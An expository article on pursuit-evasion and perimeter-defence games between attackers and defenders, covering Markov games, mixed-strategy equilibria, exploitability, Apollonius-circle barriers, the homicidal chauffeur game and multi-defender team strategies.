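# Attack-defence pursuit games between learning agents: equilibria, unequal strength and simulation results

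## Attackers, defenders and the game they play

In an attack-defence pursuit game, one side tries to reach a target or catch a quarry, and the other tries to stop it. Rufus Isaacs, an American mathematician, founded the theory of such games in the 1950s. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) lists surveillance, navigation, combat and the study of animal behaviour among its applications. Computer scientists later had these games played by learning agents, which are programs that start with little or no skill and improve with practice.

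In a simple attack-defence game, two runners (the attackers) try to cross a line and a guard (the defender) tries to touch them first. *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) analyses this game on an open field, where a runner drops out once the guard touches it or it crosses the line. The state of the game is everything one must know to continue from a given moment, which here is six numbers, two coordinates for each of the three players. An action is what a player can do at that moment, in this case move in any direction at any speed up to a maximum. The payoff is the number of runners the guard catches, which the guard tries to maximise and the runners try to minimise. The game is zero-sum because any gain to one side is an equal loss to the other.

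Wu and his co-authors treat time as continuous, as Isaacs did, in what is called a differential game. Learning agents usually play in steps, and the standard model for them is the Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a rule that gives each player a reward at every step. Both rules depend only on the current state and everyone's current actions, not on earlier play. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) proposed this model for programs that learn against each other. The model in common use until then allowed only one learner and treated all other agents as part of the environment.

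An agent's policy, called a strategy in game theory, is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the agent finds a good policy by trying actions, collecting rewards, and shifting its policy towards whatever led to more reward in total. Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. In Littman's small soccer test game, each step of delay reduced a goal's value by a tenth. This is equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that the game stops at any step, and it gives the players a reason to score soon. In a pursuit game the opponent is often learning as well, through self-play, in which agents train against current or past versions of themselves or of their learning opponents.

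*Learning to Play Pursuit-Evasion with Dynamic and Sensor Constraints* (Gonultas and Isler, 2024) gives a fuller example, in which a small robot car chases a runner around a square of 20 by 20 metres. The state has nine numbers: position, steering angle, speed and heading for the car, and position and velocity for the runner. At each step the car picks a steering rate and an acceleration, and the runner picks an acceleration along each of two axes. The car wins if it touches the runner within 500 steps. It gains 1,000 points for a capture and loses 1,000 for a timeout. At every step before that, it loses one point plus one more for each metre of distance from the runner. The runner's reward is the negative of the car's.

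That distance penalty lets a beginner learn long before its first capture, but it also changes the game. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, a car that trails five metres behind the runner for 167 steps loses as many points as it would gain from a capture. A policy that scores well on this reward may therefore not be the one that catches the runner most often.

The car in this chase also trains with a limited field of view, 90 degrees wide and 7.5 metres deep. When players must act on partial observations, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game, which is a Markov game with an extra rule that determines what each player observes.

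### Who chases whom

In perimeter defence, the defender is the pursuer and the attacker is the evader. *Cooperative Team Strategies for Multi-player Perimeter-Defense Games* (2019) presents this as target guarding, a variant of pursuit-evasion in which the pursuer has an area to protect. *Defender-Attacker-Target Game* (2018) assigns the roles the same way but notes that escape is not the attacker's main aim. This matters for strategy, because an attacker achieves nothing by running away for ever, which would be a win for an ordinary evader.

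Tag and predator-prey games reverse the roles. They have no target, so the attacker is the pursuer, the side that wants contact.

Research papers use these labels inconsistently. In the most widely used tag benchmark, Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag*, three slow "adversaries" chase one faster "good agent". Each hit earns a chaser ten points and takes ten from the runner's score. *QSIM* (2026), a paper on training cooperative teams, describes the same scenario but calls the fast runner the "adversary". Comparing results for "the adversary" across papers can therefore mean comparing the chasers in one with the runner in the other.

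Some players are pursuer and evader at once. Zhao, Ji and Zhao (2026), in *Three-Dimensional Active Defense of a Surface Target*, study a missile that chases a ship while an interceptor chases the missile. The missile is the attacker, and the ship and interceptor defend together.

In most versions, a stalemate counts as a win for the defender, who therefore only has to stop the attacker from succeeding. In *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games via Pairwise Outcomes* (2016), a defender wins by catching the attacker or by delaying it indefinitely. In the robot-car chase, a timeout likewise counts as a win for the runner.

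### Ways of being stronger

Attackers and defenders rarely have equal means, and any built-in difference between them is a strength asymmetry. The most obvious is a difference in speed. The speed ratio, ν, is the attacker's top speed divided by the defender's. In the line-crossing game the guard's top speed is 1, so ν equals the runner's top speed. Papers define the speed ratio differently. Zhao and colleagues compare the ship's speed with the missile's, but their missile and interceptor fly equally fast, so ν as defined here is 1 in their game.

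Other advantages are harder to put into one number:

- Turning and acceleration. In Isaacs's "homicidal chauffeur" game a fast driver with a wide turning circle tries to run down a slow pedestrian who can change direction at once, and neither is simply the stronger. The car that Gonultas and Isler trained reaches 2.5 metres per second against the runner's 2 along each axis, but the runner accelerates almost five times as hard.
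- Sight and timing. In *Target Defense against Sequentially Arriving Intruders* (2025), an intruder with its own sensor can pick the best place to break through once it detects the defender. If it cannot get through, it can still lead the defender to a spot from which the next intruder will be hard to stop. Defenders may also learn of events late, the case that *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (2026) treats.
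- Private knowledge. The runners whom Wu and colleagues study know their own top speeds, and the guard knows only a lower bound for each. By holding back at first they can induce the guard to go after the wrong runner, and from some starting positions this gets a runner across whom a fully informed guard would have caught.
- Reach, meaning how near a player must come. The missile in the ship game has one kill radius and the interceptor another.
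- Numbers, as with the three chasers in *Simple Tag*.
- Fuel or some other budget. *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (2026), a simulation study of one spacecraft chasing another, varies the two craft's relative capability and their manoeuvre budgets separately.

A side can be stronger in one respect and weaker in another. In the tag benchmark, for example, the attackers are slower than their prey but outnumber them three to one.

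### Who wins, and by how much

Suppose the guard stands on the line, and a runner is three metres from the line and four metres to the guard's side. If the runner dashes straight for the line, it must cover three metres before the guard covers four, so it gets across only if the speed ratio ν is above 0.75. It does better by slanting away from the guard. The best point to aim for is 6.25 metres from the guard along the line and 3.75 metres from the runner, so the runner can cross whatever the guard does if ν is above 0.6. If ν is below 0.6, the guard can catch the runner whatever path it takes.

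A side's win region is the set of starting positions from which it can force a win, and the surface between the two win regions is the barrier. For a fixed ν, Wu and colleagues find the barrier by computing the lowest point on the field that the runner can reach before the guard. The runner can force a win if that point lies beyond the line, and the guard can if it lies short of the line. The example also shows that a slower attacker can still win, depending on where the players start.

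Isaacs separated the question of who wins, which he called the game of kind, from the question of by how much, the game of degree. Zhao and colleagues treat the two as separate problems, first determining whether, from a given start, the missile can force a hit or the interceptor and the ship can prevent one. If the defenders can prevent a hit, the payoff in the game of degree is the distance between missile and ship at the moment of interception, which the missile tries to minimise. In a plain chase, the usual payoff is the time until capture. A game scored by the number of runners who get through falls somewhere between kind and degree.

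Simulations rarely map a win region. They report a success rate over many random starts, which depends on the mix of starts as well as the players' skill. *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* shows, in spacecraft simulations, that the rate also depends on how a study defines capture and when it checks for it. Against a fleeing evader, the best pursuer that steered by a fixed feedback rule succeeded in 13% of encounters when capture meant coming within 5 metres, and in 84% under another definition. When the simulation checked for capture only at the end of each ten-second step, the feedback pursuers' capture rates changed by at most 8%. Pursuers that planned ahead by sampling many possible trajectories lost up to 69%, because they tended to pass the evader at speed and be out of range by the time of the check. Comparisons of pursuit policies are therefore hard to interpret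 without knowing both the definition of capture and the timing of the check.

### Two gates

In the line-crossing game, each player sees where the others are at every instant. But when agents move in simultaneous steps, neither knows what the other is about to do, and this changes what good play looks like, as a game with two gates illustrates.

An attacker picks one of two gates to attack, and at the same moment a defender picks one to guard. If they pick different gates, the attack always succeeds. If both pick gate 1, it succeeds with probability s₁, and if both pick gate 2, with probability s₂. These two probabilities represent the attacker's strength in a direct encounter. The payoff is the probability that the attack succeeds, which the attacker tries to maximise and the defender tries to minimise.

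| | Defender at gate 1 | Defender at gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker at gate 1 | s₁ | 1 |
| Attacker at gate 2 | 1 | s₂ |

When s₁ = s₂ = 0, a guard at the attacked gate always stops the attack. A player who always chooses gate 1 loses every time once the opponent notices, so each needs a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If both choose each gate with probability one half, half the attacks succeed. Neither player can improve on that, because against an opponent who splits evenly, an attack has the same one-half chance of success whichever gate the player chooses.

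A best response is a strategy that does best against a given opponent strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. A two-player zero-sum game has a value, here one half, if the attacker can guarantee at least that much and the defender can guarantee conceding no more. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many actions has a value, provided the players may randomise, and in 1953 Lloyd Shapley extended the result to games played in steps.

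For general s₁ and s₂ (both below 1), let the defender guard gate 1 with probability q. An attack on gate 1 fails only if the defender is there and stops it, so it succeeds with probability

1 − q(1 − s₁),

and an attack on gate 2 succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)(1 − s₂).

The attacker will go wherever the chance is higher, so the defender should make the higher of the two as low as possible. Raising q makes gate 1 harder to pass and gate 2 easier. The best q is therefore the one at which both gates offer the attacker the same chance:

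q(1 − s₁) = (1 − q)(1 − s₂), which gives q = (1 − s₂) / (2 − s₁ − s₂).

The attacker's problem leads to the same equation. If it goes to gate 1 with probability p, its success is 1 − p(1 − s₁) against a defender at gate 1 and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s₂) against one at gate 2, and it does best to make those equal, so p = q. Putting this back into either expression gives the value:

V = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) / (2 − s₁ − s₂).

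With s₁ = s₂ = 0 the formulas return the coin toss and one half. Now make the attacker stronger at gate 1 only, with s₁ = 0.6 and s₂ = 0. Then q = 1/1.4 = 5/7, so both sides choose gate 1 about 71% of the time, and V = 1 − 0.4/1.4 = 5/7, so 71% of attacks succeed. (The two numbers agree because s₂ is zero: an attack on gate 2 succeeds exactly when the defender is at gate 1.)

The attacker's success rate at gate 2 has also risen from 50% to 71%, even though it has become no better there, because its strength at gate 1 has drawn the defender away. An observer who looked only at gate 2 would see an ordinary attacker getting through more often and might blame the defender.

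### What a poor strategy gives away

Suppose the attacker has gained its new strength but the defender still splits evenly between the gates. An attack on gate 1 now succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and an attack on gate 2 with probability 0.5. The attacker's best response is to go to gate 1 every time, so 80% of attacks succeed. A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does against the opponent's best response than the value of the game. For this defender it is 0.8 − 5/7, or about 0.086.

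The attacker can also waste its advantage by continuing to split its attacks evenly. The defender's best response is then to guard gate 2 all the time. Every attack on gate 1 succeeds and every attack on gate 2 fails, so the attacker's success rate is 50%, the same as before it grew stronger. The even split's exploitability is 5/7 − 1/2, or about 0.214. If both sides keep choosing between the gates evenly, 65% of attacks succeed, but that figure doesn't show that either side could do better.

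Papers measure exploitability in slightly different ways. *DiffFP* (2025), which trains agents by having them respond to their opponents' past play, adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. For the two coin-tossers, the total is 0.30. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages over the two players instead, which gives 0.15. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses "exploitability" for a score of the whole pair of strategies. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) calls its measure NashConv and notes that others call it exploitability. All these measures are zero at an equilibrium and only there, but their sizes cannot be compared without checking the formulas.

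In a game as small as this one, the best response takes a line of arithmetic to find. In a pursuit game with a large state space, researchers usually have to train an opponent to find it. Littman did this in 1994 with a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. A player who steps towards an occupied square loses the ball to the player there, so a defender who guesses the next move can block it, and a ball-carrier with a predictable policy can be stuck forever. As in the two-gate problem, only a random choice, for instance between standing still and moving south, guarantees an opening.

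He trained one pair of policies with ordinary Q-learning, which looks for the single best action in each state, and another pair with minimax-Q, a variant that optimises against a worst-case opponent and can learn to randomise. All four won more than 99% of their games against a player who moved at random. Against a hand-written opponent the results varied, and the best was 76%, by a Q-learner trained against another Q-learner. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. That Q-learner and the one trained against random play won none of their games against their challengers, while the minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5%. An unbeatable policy in this symmetrical game would win at least half its games against any challenger, so the better minimax-Q policy was exploitable by at least 12.5 percentage points and the Q-learners by the full 50.

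Any number obtained in this way is a lower bound, because a challenger that trains badly will miss weaknesses that a better one would find. The challenger does have the easier task. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) explains that once one player's policy is fixed, the game becomes an ordinary one-agent problem in which a policy without randomness is good enough. Later methods include the challenger in the main agent's training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one, Nash-DQN-Exploiter, in which a second neural network keeps estimating how the main agent's current policy would fare against an opponent playing the best response to it.

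## One attacker against one defender

Isaacs worked out the first pursuit games at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close military ties. INFORMS's *Brief Biography* of him lists a 1951 report, *Games of Pursuit*, and *Differential Games II* (Isaacs, 1954) took up the mathematical definition of a differential game. In the simplest pursuit games, one attacker and one defender move at constant speed, turn at will and see each other at every instant. For these games one can prove who wins from every starting position. The proof covers every path either player might take, whereas simulations can test only some of them.

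### The Apollonius circle

Let the attacker start at point A and the defender at point D, and let the attacker be slower, so that ν is below 1. Take the defender's speed as one unit of distance per unit of time. If both players run straight at some point z, the defender needs |z − D| units of time and the attacker needs |z − A| / ν. They arrive together if

|z − A| = ν |z − D|.

Squaring both sides and collecting the terms in z turns this into the equation of a circle:

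centre = (A − ν²D) / (1 − ν²), radius = ν |A − D| / (1 − ν²).

The Apollonius circle surrounds the attacker and contains the points that the attacker can reach before the defender. Seen from the defender, the circle's centre lies behind the attacker, so most of the circle does too.

*Guarding a Target Set from a Single Attacker in the Euclidean Space* (Lee and Bakolas, 2021) proves that this circle determines who wins for any convex target, meaning one without dents or holes. If the circle overlaps the target, the attacker picks a point in the overlap and runs straight there. The whole path lies inside the circle, so the defender can't intercept it. If the circle stays clear of the target, the defender runs towards the point of the circle nearest the target, recomputing that point as the attacker moves. The harder part of the proof is showing that the gap between circle and target then never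 shrinks, whatever the attacker does.

The attacker wins if the circle overlaps the target. If the circle only touches the target, both players reach the touching point at the same time, and papers differ on which player wins the tie.

Suppose the target is everything on or below the line y = 0, the attacker starts at (0, 4) and the defender starts at (6, 2). The players start √40, or about 6.32, apart.

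| ν | Centre of circle | Radius | Lowest point | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | (−2.00, 4.67) | 4.22 | 0.45 above the line | Defender |
| 0.53 | (−2.34, 4.78) | 4.66 | 0.12 above | Defender |
| 0.55 | (−2.60, 4.87) | 4.99 | 0.12 below | Attacker |
| 0.70 | (−5.76, 5.92) | 8.68 | 2.76 below | Attacker |

The circle's lowest point is on the line when 4 − 2ν² = ν√40, which gives ν ≈ 0.54. At that ratio the circle touches the line at (−2.47, 0), to the left of the attacker's start.

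Lee and Bakolas also work out what each side should aim for once the winner is known. A losing attacker tries to get as close to the target as possible before the defender catches it. At ν = 0.5 it should head for the circle's lowest point, where the defender catches it 0.45 above the line. If it ran straight down instead, the defender could catch it 0.95 above. A winning attacker tries to arrive with the defender as far away as possible. At ν = 0.7, if it runs straight down, it crosses with the defender only 0.61 away, but if it slants left to (−3.77, 0), the defender is 2.12 away. In both cases the best paths are straight lines, because the payoff depends only on where the game ends and each player's speed is the same everywhere on the field.

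### Why a small change flips the result

In the table, the lowest point of the circle falls by only 0.24 between ν = 0.53 and ν = 0.55, but that takes it across the line. Who wins depends only on which side of the line this point is on, so the winner changes.

The barrier gives another view of the same thing. If the defender's height above the line is h and the horizontal distance between the players is d, the attacker wins from any height up to

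ν √(h² + d² / (1 − ν²)).

With h = 2 and d = 6 this limit is 3.61 at ν = 0.5 and 6.05 at ν = 0.7. The attacker starts at height 4, so the barrier passes over it somewhere between the two. An attacker at height 10 would lose at either speed. Speed therefore matters most to players who start near the barrier, and a success rate averaged over many random starts will rise smoothly even though each single start flips all at once. (Learned policies have a threshold too, but they play imperfectly and it need not fall at the same ν.)

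Extra attacker speed also has more effect as the players' speeds become closer, because the circle's size depends on 1 / (1 − ν²). Raising ν from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the circle's lowest point down by about 1.25, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 moves it down by 3.74. At ν = 1 the circle becomes a straight line halfway between the players. Above 1 the circle surrounds the defender instead, and no circle can cover an endless line, so a faster attacker always gets past a defender who has to make exact contact.

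Isaacs called the barrier semipermeable, meaning that a player on the winning side can always stop the other from forcing a way across it, but can still lose by playing badly. For example, the defender at ν = 0.5 should win, but it can lose if it uses pure pursuit, the most natural way to chase, which means always running towards the attacker's current position. If the attacker runs in a straight line about 25 degrees to the left of straight down, it reaches the line after a distance of 4.41, while a pure pursuer would catch it only after it had run 4.46.

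Neither side needs to randomise in this game, unlike the players at the two gates. The gap between circle and target changes at a rate that is the sum of two terms, one set by the defender's heading and the other by the attacker's. Each player's best heading therefore does not depend on the opponent's current heading, so neither gains by being unpredictable.

### Speed against agility

On an open field, a faster pursuer who can turn freely always catches a slower evader. Isaacs's homicidal chauffeur game limits how sharply the pursuer can turn. The attacker drives a fast car with a wide turning circle, and the defender is a slower pedestrian who can change direction instantly. They move on an unbounded plane, and the driver wins by coming within a set distance of the pedestrian.

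Merz (1971), in *The Homicidal Chauffeur*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, solved the game in terms of two numbers. One is the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's, which is 1/ν and which I will write as m. The other, β, is the driver's reach divided by the car's turning radius. The driver can force a capture from every starting position if

β > m arcsin m + √(1 − m²) − 1,

with the angle in radians.

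*The Homicidal Chauffeur and Other Games*, an elementary account, derives the formula from the pedestrian's motion as seen from the car. The car stays at the origin, pointing up the page, and its turning radius is the unit of length. When the car turns hard right, everything else appears to rotate around the centre of the car's turning circle, one unit to the right. The pedestrian is safe near that centre because the car can't turn tightly enough to get there. If both play their best, the pedestrian appears to follow the curve traced by the end of a taut string as it winds onto a circle of radius m around that centre.

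The relevant curve just touches the edge of the driver's reach. At the point of contact, the free part of the string has length √(1 − m²) − β. As the curve is traced back in time, the string unwinds, and its free part is m arcsin m longer by the time it is level. The car's centre line is one unit from the turning centre, so the curve reaches the centre line only if the level string is at least one unit long. If it is, the curve meets its mirror image from a left turn, and the two close off a small three-sided zone in front of the car. Setting the level string's length equal to 1 gives the borderline case of the formula.

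A pedestrian outside a closed zone can dodge forever, using what Merz calls the sidestep of the bullfighter. If the two curves don't meet, the driver can win from anywhere, though sometimes only by first driving away to make room for the turn. The barrier then becomes a line where the capture time jumps, from a quick hit on one side to a long detour on the other.

For a car twice as fast as the pedestrian, the formula gives β > 0.128. If the turning radius is 10 metres, a driver with a reach of 1.2 metres catches only a pedestrian who starts in the zone ahead, while a driver with a reach of 1.3 metres catches the pedestrian from any starting point. If the car is four times as fast, a reach of 0.31 metres is enough to do this. With a reach of 1 metre, the car has to be about 2.26 times as fast as the pedestrian. The driver can therefore make up for poor turning with either speed or reach.

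Describing the best play is far more complicated than determining who wins. Merz found more than 20 qualitatively different forms of the solution, depending on m and β. In some, a pedestrian behind the car runs after it to delay its turn. Merz had no proof that his list was complete, but he thought further forms unlikely after working through many cases numerically.

So far, the driver has known how fast the pedestrian can run. Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game*. Their pedestrian can choose between two speeds, and the driver must estimate the top speed from what the pedestrian has done so far. They proved that the barriers for two different speeds never cross, so there are positions between them from which the driver should turn towards a pedestrian of one speed and away from a pedestrian of the other.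 If the driver's best plan at both speeds is to turn towards the pedestrian, line up and chase along a straight line, slowing down doesn't help the pedestrian, because the faster pedestrian always lasts longer. In numerical examples from some other starting positions, the pedestrian delays capture by moving slowly and then speeding up, but they computed this gain case by case and did not prove it.

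### A target that can run

In the target-attacker-defender game, the target is a moving aircraft, and the attacker and defender are both missiles. The game ends when the attacker reaches the target or the defender reaches the attacker. Besides ν, the game has a second speed ratio, α, which is the target's speed divided by the attacker's. The game assumes that α is below 1, because a faster target could escape without the defender.

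Although three players take part, the Apollonius circle between attacker and defender still does most of the work. A target outside the circle is safe at any speed, because the defender can cover it. A target inside has to get out before the attacker reaches it. Garcia, Casbeer and Pachter (2015), in *Active Target Defense Differential Game with a Fast Defender*, worked out how fast it must be. With |TD|, |TA| and |AD| for the starting distances between the players, their result amounts to

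α > (|TD| − |TA| / ν) / |AD|.

When the two missiles are equally fast (ν = 1), the target escapes if |TD| − |TA| < α |AD|. The difference between the two distances is constant along the boundary of the target's safe region, so the boundary is one branch of a hyperbola. *Escape Regions of the Active Target Defense Differential Game* (Garcia, Casbeer and Pachter, 2015) gives an example with the attacker at (6, 0), the defender at (−6, 0) and the target at (3, 2), where the critical α is 0.47. A target with α = 0.5 escapes, but the attacker is only 0.21 away from it when the defender hits the attacker.

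A faster defender makes it easier for the target to escape. From the same positions, the critical α falls to 0.39 when ν = 0.8 and to 0.17 when ν = 0.5. A slower defender is no use if it has to make exact contact. Garcia, Casbeer and Pachter (2020), in *The Complete Differential Game of Active Target Defense*, point out that the attacker can always go around it and then catch the target, even if the target and defender meet. The target is safe anywhere on the defender's side of the field when ν = 1, but nowhere when ν is above 1.

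The two endings need different payoffs. If the defender can force an interception, the payoff is the distance between attacker and target at that moment, as in the ship game. An attacker intercepted near the target may still do some damage. If the attacker can force a capture, it tries to capture the target far from the defender.

This choice of payoff affects which strategies the analysis recommends. An earlier paper used time to capture as the payoff in the attacker's winning region, which led to pure pursuit as the attacker's strategy. In 2020, Garcia and colleagues gave a counterexample in which an attacker starts in its own winning region and runs straight at the target, but loses because the defender intercepts it first. The earlier paper had identified the winning regions correctly, but its strategy did not guarantee the attacker a win from its own region. The 2020 paper addresses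 this problem by showing that its own strategies satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, the standard test of a solution. Roughly, the equation requires that the value of the game stay constant over time when both sides play their best.

The defenders don't need to know the attacker's strategy. In one simulation from the fast-defender paper, the attacker steered by proportional navigation, a common missile guidance rule. The defenders, unaware of this, continually recomputed their headings from the positions alone, and the attacker finished 5.61 from the target. If the attacker had played optimally, that distance would have been 5.37.

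### A defender who sees late

A defender fast enough to win with current information can still lose if its information is delayed. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (2026) gives the first optimal strategies for this case. The defender is faster than the attacker and has a reach r, but it sees only where the attacker was τ units of time ago. Both players know τ, and the defender stands still until its first information arrives.

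The delay amounts to a head start. With the defender's speed again set to 1, the attacker arrives at z just as the defender gets within reach of it if

|z − A| / ν = |z − D| + τ − r.

Delay and reach affect the boundary only through their difference. A delay of one unit of time cancels a reach of one unit of distance, and the boundary is then the ordinary Apollonius circle. Otherwise it is a slightly different oval, which the paper proves is convex. In either case, the attacker wins if the boundary touches the target.

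In the earlier example with ν = 0.5, a defender with reach r = 1 and delay τ = 1 wins as before, 0.45 above the line, because the reach and the delay cancel. Once τ passes about 1.69, the attacker gets across. At τ = 2, the defender can trail the attacker indefinitely without catching it. The best a delayed defender can do is run to where the attacker was a time τ earlier, and by then the attacker has moved on by ντ, which now equals the defender's reach. The paper excludes this case by assuming that r is larger than ντ.

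Besides gaining time, the attacker can calculate the defender's movements over the next τ units in advance, because they depend on what the attacker has already done. The paper proves that its strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that they remain best responses to each other from every later point of the game.

Its one-on-one simulation has a target of radius 0.4, ν = 0.5, and a delay τ and reach r both equal to 0.2. When both sides play the equilibrium, the attacker gets within 1.337 of the target. An attacker that heads straight for the target gets no closer than 1.390, and a defender that chases the last position it saw lets the attacker get within 1.257. In these runs, each side does worse when it deviates from the equilibrium. The runs don't measure how much delay harms the defender, because the delay and the reach cancel exactly, and the ordinary Apollonius circle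 gives the same 1.337 for a defender with neither.

### What the proofs rest on

All these results assume that both players know exactly the speeds, the reach and each other's positions, or at least how old their information is. According to Weintraub and colleagues, Isaacs thought that restricting the players' information "appears to be the most vital area for future research". The two-speed pedestrian and the runners in the line-crossing game, who hide their top speeds from the guard, show how much a single unknown number can matter. A player who has the wrong value of ν, for example, will draw the wrong Apollonius circle.

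The players also move more simply than any vehicle. All except the chauffeur turn instantly, and none has to accelerate or brake. Limiting the chauffeur's turning was enough to replace a circle with more than 20 kinds of solution. Merz first planned to study two cars chasing each other, a game that takes three numbers to describe instead of two. Working on it made him doubt that anyone understood the simpler chauffeur game, so he went back to that. Garcia and colleagues note that Isaacs's method scales poorly with the number of variables. Most games with realistic vehicles or several players a side have no formula for the barrier, so researchers must compute an approximation.

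Lee and Bakolas also assume open ground and a convex target that the defender can run through. Walls can change the answer completely. In the old puzzle of a lion and a gladiator who run equally fast in a closed circular arena, the gladiator can avoid exact contact forever by following a zigzag path of infinite length, even though he is confined to the arena.

A player facing a weak opponent may want more than the value of the game. The defenders who faced the missile using proportional navigation got more than their guaranteed 5.37, but they might have done better still if they had known the missile's rule and planned against it. A strategy built on the barrier is not designed to find such weaknesses. A proof that a winning strategy exists also does not imply that a learning agent will find it. Pure pursuit looks sensible and works from many starting positions but loses near the barrier,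 and an agent that seldom starts there has little reason to learn anything better.

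## Teams and the trade between numbers and speed

A game of 39 attackers against 40 defenders takes 118 numbers to describe, two coordinates for each attacker on the field and one for each defender running along a wall. Nobody can solve the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation directly at that size. Researchers usually prove results about teams by splitting the large game into small ones whose winners they know, then working out how much of the small games' guarantees survives when everybody plays at once.

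### Pairing off

Daigo Shishika and colleagues, in *Cooperative Team Strategies for Multi-player Perimeter-Defense Games*, analyse a game in which defenders stay on the edge of a convex area and move at least as fast as the attackers, so ν is at most 1. A defender catches an attacker by touching it, which removes both from the game. The payoff is the number of attackers that get in. All players can see one another at every instant, so none needs to randomise, alone or in coordination with a teammate.

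The smallest subgame has one defender and one attacker. On a straight stretch of wall, the defender's height is zero, which simplifies the barrier formula for the line-crossing game. The attacker gets in if its distance from the wall is less than ν / √(1 − ν²) times its sideways distance from the defender. With ν = 0.6 that factor is 0.75, so a defender can stop any attacker that is 3 metres out and less than 4 metres to the side. The defender's win region is a wedge that opens outwards from where it stands. On a closed perimeter, the barrier bends round and returns to the defender, but an attacker still cannot cross the half on the side towards which the defender is running.

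Suppose two defenders stand 10 metres apart on the wall, with an attacker 3.5 metres out and level with the midpoint between them. Either defender alone would lose, since 3.5 is less than 0.75 × 5. Against the left-hand defender alone, the attacker would slant to the right and reach the wall 7.6 metres from that defender, but only 2.4 metres from the right-hand one. If both defenders run inwards, the attacker's best target is the midpoint. In the time it takes to get there, a defender can run 5.8 metres, and each needs to run only 5. To beat the pair from level with the midpoint, the attacker would have to start within 3 metres of the wall, compared with 3.75 against one defender. Shishika and his co-authors call this manoeuvre a pincer. Their earlier work showed that the attacker always enters the win region of one of the two defenders before it reaches the wall, and that defender can then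 win alone.

Larger teams must decide which defender takes which attacker. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games via Pairwise Outcomes*, by Chen, Zhou and Tomlin, finds the attackers each defender could stop alone, then forms as many of these defender-attacker pairs as possible, using each player at most once. This is a maximum matching, and a computer finds it quickly even for large teams. If the matching has k pairs and each matched defender plays its own one-on-one strategy, the team stops at least k attackers. The defenders need not all use the same strategy. A defender with a cruder strategy has a smaller win region and therefore fewer possible pairings, but the guarantee still holds. Agasti, Reddy and Bhikkaji (2023) extended the method to three dimensions for teams with at least as many defenders as attackers, using a linear program to choose the pairs.

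### What pairing off misses

Matching considers only one-on-one games, so it never sends two defenders after one attacker. If the example had a second attacker, also level with the midpoint but 6 metres out, either defender could stop that attacker alone, but neither could stop the nearer one alone. The matching would therefore assign one defender to the farther attacker and concede the nearer one.

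The defenders can do better by closing in on the nearer attacker together. Meanwhile, the farther attacker stays inside both defenders' win regions, because to leave, it would have to cross the half of each defender's barrier that the defender is running towards. Once the nearer attacker is in one defender's win region, the other defender goes after the farther one, and neither attacker gets in.

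An earlier method from Shishika and colleagues added defender pairs to the assignment problem, but it never gave a defender two jobs at once, so it missed cases that require this. It was also slow, because the assignment became NP-hard, and no fast general method is known for such problems. Their later algorithm assigns the pincers first, even if that puts one defender in two of them, and then matches the remaining players. It repeats this at every moment as the players move. In one simulated game of six defenders against five attackers, matching at the start would have let one attacker through. The defenders could guarantee stopping all five only if one of them joined a pincer with the neighbour on one side and then another with the neighbour on the other. The algorithm did this without looking ahead.

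They also use a counting argument from the attackers' side to show when no defence could do better. For any two defenders, suppose that *a* attackers could beat both of them to the middle of the stretch of wall between them, and that *b* other defenders stand inside that stretch. If all *a* attackers run for the middle, nobody from outside the stretch arrives in time, and the *b* defenders inside can catch at most one attacker each, so at least *a* − *b* attackers get in. Adding this up over separate stretches, chosen to make the total as large as possible, gives a score that the attackers can guarantee.

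The defenders' algorithm first ignores as many attackers as the attacking team can guarantee to get through. Shishika and colleagues prove that it stops all the rest if, in every stretch, the number of attackers who could beat each of the two end defenders separately is at most one more than the number of defenders inside. The attackers' guaranteed minimum score then equals the defenders' guaranteed maximum, which gives the value of the game without solving an equation in 118 variables. If the condition fails, the attackers can still guarantee their score, but there is no proof that the defenders can hold them to it.

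The advantage of the pincer method over matching depends on how far from the wall the attackers start. The authors computed both guarantees for 40 defenders and 39 equally fast attackers, with 10,000 random starting positions for each distance. If the attackers start very close to the wall, almost all of them get in under either method. If they start far away, matching does nearly as well as the pincer method. At a distance of 0.1 units, the pincer method concedes about 20 attackers, give or take 7, and for the worst formations matching guarantees up to about 15 fewer catches. These numbers are guarantees computed at the start of a game, not results of games played out. A team that kept recomputing its matching as the players moved might do better than its initial guarantee.

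### Outnumbering a faster attacker

Defenders slower than the attacker have a chance of holding a closed perimeter, but not an endless line, provided that each can cover some width. In *Multi-Defender Single-Attacker Perimeter Defense Game on a Cylinder*, Otte and Groß (2026) worked out how long a perimeter such defenders can hold.

Each of n defenders covers a stretch of width d and moves at speed v around the loop. A single attacker, with speed v_a greater than v, starts right beside the wall at a point that a defender is covering. It can't enter there, so it runs along the wall towards a gap. The defender in front of it runs the same way and slowly loses ground. If the attacker begins at the trailing edge of that defender's stretch, it runs off the leading edge after a time

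t = d / (v_a − v).

Meanwhile all the other defenders run the opposite way round the loop. The next defender and the current one approach each other at speed 2v, so in the time t they can close a gap of

2vt = d · 2v / (v_a − v).

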